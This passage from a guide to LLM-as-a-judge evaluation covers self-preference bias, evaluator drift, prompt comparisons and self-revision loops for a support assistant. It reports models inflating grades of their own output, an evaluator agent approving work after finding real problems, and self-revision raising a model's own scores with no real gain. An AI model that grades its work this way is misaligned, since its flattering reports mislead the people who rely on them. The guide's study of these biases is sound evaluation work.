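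Gemini's 37 points may not all be favouritism. The only weak agent in the test was built on Gemini, so an evaluator that failed to detect any poor work would have produced much the same result. Grading a weak agent built on another model would help separate the two explanations. Arize's 95% intervals, mostly within three points either way, also look too narrow for 50 questions with three possible grades. The Gemini result is large enough to hold with wider intervals, but the negative figures for Claude and Qwen are less certain.

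### Separating leniency, favouritism and noise

A regression like the one Spiliopoulou and colleagues used can also cover several graders and several generators at once. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out a framework for this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its basic form is:

score = overall average + grader's leniency + generator's quality + extra for this grader with this generator

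The model includes people as additional graders, and its last term measures any self-preference. The full version handles scores that come in steps, such as 1 to 10, and gives a range of plausible values for each effect. A team can add terms for reply length or question difficulty.

The framework can also show why graders disagree. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which suggests that the graders barely agreed. After the researchers removed each grader's average leniency, agreement was much higher. The graders had mostly ranked the answers alike but used different parts of the scale. A team that saw only the original alpha might have discarded an evaluator that needed a simple adjustment.

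Dubois and colleagues use only simulated data, so their examples show how the method works but not how real evaluators behave. The last term also can't distinguish favouritism from an inability to spot poor work, so it wouldn't settle the question about Gemini in Arize's test.

### When the generator changes

Self-preference makes an evaluator's rates depend on which model wrote the replies, so correcting with rates measured on another model's replies can make the estimate less accurate. Suppose GPT-4's TNR is 0.40 on its own replies, but the shop measures it on another model's replies and gets 0.80. The formula then changes the reported 91.5% to 95.3%, which is further from the true 90% than the uncorrected figure.

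Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind when two evaluators graded answers to exam questions by two small models. The table shows TPR + TNR − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect evaluator:

| Subject and evaluator | Answers by Gemma 3 12B | Answers by Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
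| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both evaluators were far worse at grading Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. The gap was nearly as large for Mistral Large, which is unrelated to either generator, as for Gemma 4. An evaluator's rates can therefore vary between generators even when it is unrelated to them.

Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen in biology, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of rates increased that deficit to 33 points, and using separate rates for each model gave a range too wide to be useful. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 14.9 points. Fiedler concludes that when an evaluator is this poor, the team should make a weaker claim rather than look for the method with the most favourable result.

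If the shop moves its assistant from GPT-4 to a newer model, it therefore needs people to label some of the new model's replies.

### When the evaluator changes

Suppose the reported pass rate rises from 87.5% to 91.5% in a month. The assistant may have improved, but replacing the unrelated evaluator with GPT-4 would produce the same rise even if the replies hadn't changed.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) kept the answers fixed and upgraded only the evaluator, testing four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax M2. Only the upgrade from the smallest Qwen3 model (1.7B) to the next (4B) reliably improved accuracy, and it did so on only two of the four datasets. Consecutive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points on the pairwise tests. On 200 answers to technical questions, Qwen3 32B matched the human labels 53% of the time and the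 1.7B model 59.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar scores, as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5 showed in the test by Liu and colleagues.

Other studies have found much larger changes between versions:

- *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2 in a system that selected the top 30% of proposals. The new version changed 59% of the selection and gave 93% of all proposals the same score.
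- *LLM Judges as Raters* examined five version changes among models that score essays. Strictness shifted in all five, and agreement with human scores clearly changed in four. For Claude Sonnet, agreement rose from version 4 to 4.5, then fell by more than it had gained in version 4.6.

The shop can detect such changes by keeping a fixed set of labelled replies and having the evaluator regrade it regularly. If the scores on the fixed set change, the evaluator has changed. If only the scores on new replies change, the likely cause is the assistant or the questions customers are asking. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to tell these cases apart, and simulates a changed evaluator by switching to a smaller model or making the prompt stricter. The evaluator may therefore need a new check after a prompt edit, just as it does after a model change.

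Checking a new evaluator takes less work than checking a new generator. The shop can run the new evaluator on replies that people have already labelled, as long as the same assistant wrote them, and compare its TPR and TNR with the old evaluator's right away. A new generator writes new replies, which people have to label first.

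## When self-evaluation is acceptable

Once the shop has a set of labelled replies, it can measure whether GPT-4 grades its own output well enough. Until then, it has to choose an evaluator on some other basis, and the published advice conflicts.

### What suppliers recommend

The sample code in Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* includes a comment that it is "generally best practice" to evaluate with a different model, but the line below uses Claude Opus 5, which also wrote the output. One of these samples grades the tone of customer-service replies. The documentation doesn't explain the advice or why the samples depart from it.

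*Building evals*, an Anthropic tutorial (Albert, 2024), calls Claude "highly capable of grading itself". Its demonstration covers three answers and gives the evaluator a description of what each correct answer should contain. A shop seldom has such a description for a new message. Albert adds that the only way to know whether an evaluator suits a task is to try it and read some samples.

Google's October 2026 guidance is more cautious. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports Google's warning that evaluators may overrate their own outputs and those of related models. Google recommends grading the same output several times, measuring chance-corrected agreement with people, and comparing at least two models. But Google's course for web developers, *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, recommends choosing the evaluator for its reasoning, speed and cost, and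 has no rule against using the generator as the evaluator.

OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* recommends using the most capable model available as the judge and calibrating it against human feedback. It warns about bias from answer order and length but doesn't mention self-preference. A team whose assistant already runs on OpenAI's best model would therefore be using that model to judge its own outputs if it followed this advice. OpenAI also recommends pairwise comparison as one of two reliable formats, although Pombal and colleagues found the most self-preference in that format.

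Vendors of evaluation tools mostly treat the choice of evaluator model as a question of accuracy and cost. Arize's documentation suggests that a smaller model is often enough, because an evaluator only has to classify outputs. TruLens' *Choosing an OpenAI Judge Model for Your RAG Evals* compares three models on a small human-labelled set that includes customer support, but all three are from OpenAI.

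### The argument for using the same model

Hamel Husain makes the fullest case for self-evaluation in *Can I use the same model for both the main task* (hamel.dev, 2025). He considers using the same model "usually fine" because grading is a different task from writing. He recommends evaluators that answer one narrow yes-or-no question, and in his experience a team can usually tune these to match human labels. He would try another model only if the tuning fails, because adding a provider takes effort.

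Self-evaluation is acceptable when the model still catches enough of its own wrong replies. A team can check this by measuring the model's true positive and true negative rates as an evaluator on held-out replies from the team's own assistant. These rates already reflect any self-preference, as well as any errors the model makes both when generating and when evaluating.

The claim that grading is a different task from generating holds for narrow questions, such as whether a reply states the wrong refund period. It is weaker when the question is whether the reply applies the refund policy correctly, because the model has to interpret the policy again. Husain gives no figures for how often the tuning succeeds.

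Another weakness of his procedure is that it stops at the first acceptable evaluator. A shop satisfied with a TNR of 80% won't discover that another model reaches 90%. Once people have labelled 200 replies, grading them with a second model costs a few dollars at most, so a shop that already has access to one should run the comparison even when GPT-4 has passed.

### Prototypes

Self-evaluation is easiest to defend while a developer is still building the assistant. There are no customers to harm, the developer reads many of the replies, and quick feedback is worth more than a precise score. Failures are also common, which makes even a poor evaluator useful. The table assumes that GPT-4 passes 95% of good replies and catches 40% of wrong ones at every stage:

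| Stage | Wrong replies per 1,000 | Wrong replies caught | Good replies failed | Share of fails that are deserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 400 | 160 | 30 | 84% |
| Early release | 100 | 40 | 45 | 47% |
| Mature product | 20 | 8 | 49 | 14% |

In the prototype, GPT-4 misses 240 errors, but the 160 it catches give the developer enough to work on. It may also catch more than 40% of errors at this stage, because early failures are often obvious, such as a reply that ignores the question. The main risk is that the developer reads only the failed replies and never sees a kind of error that GPT-4 always passes. Reading a few dozen passed replies after each round of changes reduces this risk.

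Once the product is mature, false alarms take up most of the reviewer's time. Changing the model wouldn't fix this, since even the unrelated evaluator, which catches 80% of errors, would be right in only about a quarter of its fails. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. At first, only 0.6% of its evaluators' flags were correct. The company raised the share to 49% by requiring several runs of an evaluator to agree on a fail, choosing a model separately for each check, and softening the rubrics. All 21 evaluators still caught every case in a synthetic set of severe failures, but the test didn't measure how many subtle ones they now miss.

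Developers can also improve self-evaluation. In March 2026 Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described building apps with Claude agents, which tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. He had a separate agent, also running on Claude, click through each app in a browser and grade it. At first this agent would find a real problem, decide it was minor and approve the work anyway. Rajasekaran compared its logs with his own judgement and rewrote its prompt over several rounds until he found its grading reasonable.

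He found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work. In one test, a single agent built a game maker whose games didn't respond to the controls, while the full system built one that worked. But the full system also had a planning agent and cost over 20 times as much, so the test doesn't isolate the evaluator's contribution. With the next version of Claude, he found the evaluator unnecessary for tasks the generator could already do reliably.

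### Comparing two prompts for one model

Teams often use self-evaluation to compare two prompts for the same assistant. GPT-4 writes both sets of replies, so its leniency should apply equally to both and cancel out. In the earlier example, a true gain of 5 points appeared as a gain of 1.75 points, which is in the right direction but too small.

This works only if GPT-4 catches the same share of errors in both versions. Suppose version B tells the assistant to justify its answers by citing the policy. Its wrong replies now come with plausible reasons, so GPT-4 catches fewer of them:

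| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that are acceptable | 80% | 78% |
| TPR | 95% | 95% |
| TNR | 40% | 30% |
| Good replies passed, as a share of all replies | 76.0% | 74.1% |
| Wrong replies passed, as a share of all replies | 12.0% | 15.4% |
| Reported pass rate | 88.0% | 89.5% |

Version B is worse but appears better. The numbers are invented, but most evaluators in AICET's study of programming feedback had even lower TNRs. A much smaller drop would also reverse the result, since B scores higher once GPT-4's TNR on B's replies falls below about 37%. An unrelated evaluator has more room for error, but one that catches 80% of A's errors would make the same mistake if it caught fewer than about 73% of B's.

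Collecting more verdicts makes this problem worse, because with 10,000 replies from each version, B's false lead of 1.5 points would be statistically significant. Human labels would show the true order, but reliably detecting a 2-point difference would take about 6,500 labels per version. The shop should therefore treat a small lead as a tie and have someone read the wrong replies from both versions to see which errors are more serious.

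Random variation is another reason for caution. Scale AI, which compares agents that differ in one small respect, found that the results of the same test could change by 10% to 15% from day to day. If a new prompt scores higher but loses its lead when a team repeats the test a week later, the first result isn't a reason to switch prompts.

The risk grows when software tries many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one. Some prompts score well by luck, and others because the evaluator misses their errors. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) found that such searches overstate improvement. Testing the first and last versions on 64 examples not used in the search cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7.

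Testing on new examples corrects for luck but not for the evaluator's bias. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) therefore requires an independent final test, with tasks that did not influence the search and a grader that does not share the systematic errors of the evaluator that guided it. For example, if GPT-4 picked the winning prompt, neither GPT-4 nor an evaluator with the same systematic errors should grade the final test.

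*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes two failures in such a search. In one, a labelling error led the search to produce an agent that scored better but performed worse. In the other, a fault in reading the evaluator's output led it to choose a prompt with most of the content removed. Neither fault was self-preference, but any consistent bias could misdirect a search in the same way.

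### What a wrong verdict costs

Whether self-evaluation will do depends largely on what happens after a mistake:

| Use | Cost of a wrong verdict | Will self-evaluation do? | What should end its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | A developer's time | Yes | The developer keeps finding serious errors among the passes |
| Regression tests | An old error returns | Yes, if the prompt includes the right answer | It passes a stored reply that is known to be wrong |
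| Release decisions | Every customer gets a worse assistant | Only for large differences, with people checking both versions | The versions are close, or the new one makes different kinds of error |
| Comparing suppliers | Months with the wrong supplier | No, if the evaluator's developer is a candidate | It should not start |
| Blocking live replies | A customer acts on a false promise | Only for narrow checks with a measured TNR | The TNR falls below the shop's limit, or a serious error gets through |
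| Producing training data | The next model learns the error | Only where code or people can confirm the verdicts | Its scores rise but people's scores don't |

Regression tests check that a new version hasn't brought back an old failure. They suit self-evaluation because the team already knows what went wrong in each case and can put the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt. The team can also test the evaluator by including the original wrong replies, all of which should fail.

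The case against self-evaluation is clearest when the shop is comparing suppliers. If it is choosing between GPT-4 and Claude, it should have people or a model unrelated to both judge the outputs.

If the shop blocks replies, it also needs a way to handle the rejected ones. Netflix uses one model to write short explanations of its recommendations and an AI evaluator to approve them, though it hasn't named the models. According to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese account of a post by Netflix's engineers, the system discards any doubtful explanation. People regrade about 300 explanations a week and approve every change to the rubric. Netflix loses little by discarding a good explanation, since the viewer can still watch the film. But a support customer needs an answer, so each blocked reply has to go to a human agent.

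Training data needs more care because one wrong verdict can affect many later replies. Suppose the shop trains a small model on replies that GPT-4 wrote and then approved. In the running example, GPT-4 approves 915 of 1,000 replies, and 60 of the approved replies (6.6%) are wrong. That is better than the 10% error rate before filtering, but filtering with the unrelated evaluator would lower it to 2.3%. GPT-4 has also already missed the remaining errors once, so it would probably miss them again when grading the new model.

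### When a model revises its own draft

Some assistants criticise and rewrite their own replies before sending them. This carries a different risk from grading because the model's judgement changes the text the customer receives, whereas a lenient grade leaves the reply unchanged and a person can correct the grade later.

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a model repeats this process ten times. One task was translation from languages such as Yoruba into English. In each round, the model listed the errors in its translation, rewrote it and scored the result, keeping the new version only if it scored higher than the old one. Scores ranged from −25 for the worst possible translation to 0 for a perfect one.

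A graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations from before the first revision and after the tenth. The table shows how many points higher the models' own scores were:

| Model | Before revision | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The translations had not measurably improved, although they scored higher on an automatic measure of fluency. In one example, the original sentence was about mice that used to have diabetes and no longer did, but GPT-4 wrote that four healthy rats had developed it. After two revisions, the text still said that the animals had developed diabetes. GPT-4 had raised its score for the translation from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score was still −11.

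Part of this growth comes from the procedure itself. Because the loop kept only rewrites that GPT-4 scored higher, GPT-4's score could rise but never fall, whereas the human score could do either. An unrelated evaluator that made random mistakes would also have increasingly overrated the rewrites. The experiment is therefore good evidence that self-revision inflates a model's scores, but weaker evidence that favouritism is the cause.

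The same problem affects another test in the paper, in which models picked the best of several translations, as they might when selecting training data. Llama 2 7B overrated its translation by 8.75 points on average when it generated only one, but by 20.9 points when it picked the one it scored highest out of 32. Because the scores are imperfect, picking the highest of 32 tends to select the most overrated translation, whoever wrote them.

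Revision worked when the feedback drew on outside information. Xu, Zhu and colleagues replaced GPT-4's criticism with feedback from a program that had access to a correct translation. The program marked where the errors were without giving the corrections, and in the diabetes example the human-assigned score rose from −11 to −1 in two revisions. A support assistant can get similar help from the relevant policy clause.

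The models in these experiments date from 2023 and early 2024, but newer work has found similar problems. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a study in which a model's own evaluator accepted more and more of its answers while accuracy stayed the same. Rajasekaran's design agents worked for 5 to 15 rounds. Later designs were generally better, but he regularly preferred a middle design to the last one.

Repeated training on a model's own output is less dangerous than these results might suggest. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) gave models a trait and then repeatedly trained them on text they had generated. The trait rarely grew stronger, and when it did, changing the random seed usually removed the effect. The exception was direct preference optimisation applied repeatedly to the same model, which could make it more biased while it still seemed to work normally. Restarting from the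 original model in each cycle prevented this.

If the shop wants its assistant to revise replies, it should limit the number of rounds and use something other than the model's approval to decide when to stop. *WinSyn* (2026), a system for generating business questions and answers, has a model write the criticism but uses fixed rules to reach the verdict. It also uses a separate prompt for the critic and, where possible, a separate call. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) recommends grading records in outside systems rather than the agent's account of its work. If a reply promises a refund, that record might be the purchase date. The shop should also have people compare a sample of first drafts with the final versions, since revision may have made some replies worse.

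### What a second provider costs

Price is seldom a good reason to avoid a second provider. Soumik found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, at about 0.1 cents per verdict, agreed with the correct labels slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 4 did at about 1.5 cents. At 2025 prices, evaluating 1,000 replies a day would cost about $365 a year with Gemini and $5,500 with Claude. A different evaluator can therefore be cheaper as well as less closely related to the model that generated the output.

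Privacy and contract requirements can be a bigger obstacle to using a second provider. Support conversations contain names, addresses and sometimes health or payment details, and the second provider would receive them too. Under EU data protection law, the shop needs a contract with every company that processes this data on its behalf. The shop can reduce the exposure by removing personal details before grading, running an open model on its own machines, or using a cloud platform that offers several developers' models under one agreement.

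Delay matters mainly when the check must finish before the reply is sent, and much of it comes from making a second call, whichever company provides the model. A second provider adds another possible point of failure. If each service is available 99.5% of the time and their outages are independent, both are available only 99.0% of the time. The shop has to decide in advance whether replies go out unchecked during an outage or wait for a human agent.

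These costs are easier to judge when compared with the errors a new evaluator would catch. In the running example, the unrelated evaluator catches 40 more wrong replies per 1,000 than GPT-4 does. If the shop uses it to block wrong replies and each missed error costs $40, the shop saves $1,600 per 1,000 replies. A $20,000 provider setup would pay for itself after 12,500 replies, or less than two weeks at 1,000 a day. But if tests on the shop's own replies show that the new evaluator catches only one more error per 1,000, recovering the same cost would take over 16 months.

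A shop that can't justify sending every reply to a second provider could send a small random sample with personal details removed. GPT-4 would still grade everything, and people would read the sampled replies where the two models disagree and a few where they agree. If the second model keeps finding real errors that GPT-4 passed, the shop has a reason to use it more widely.
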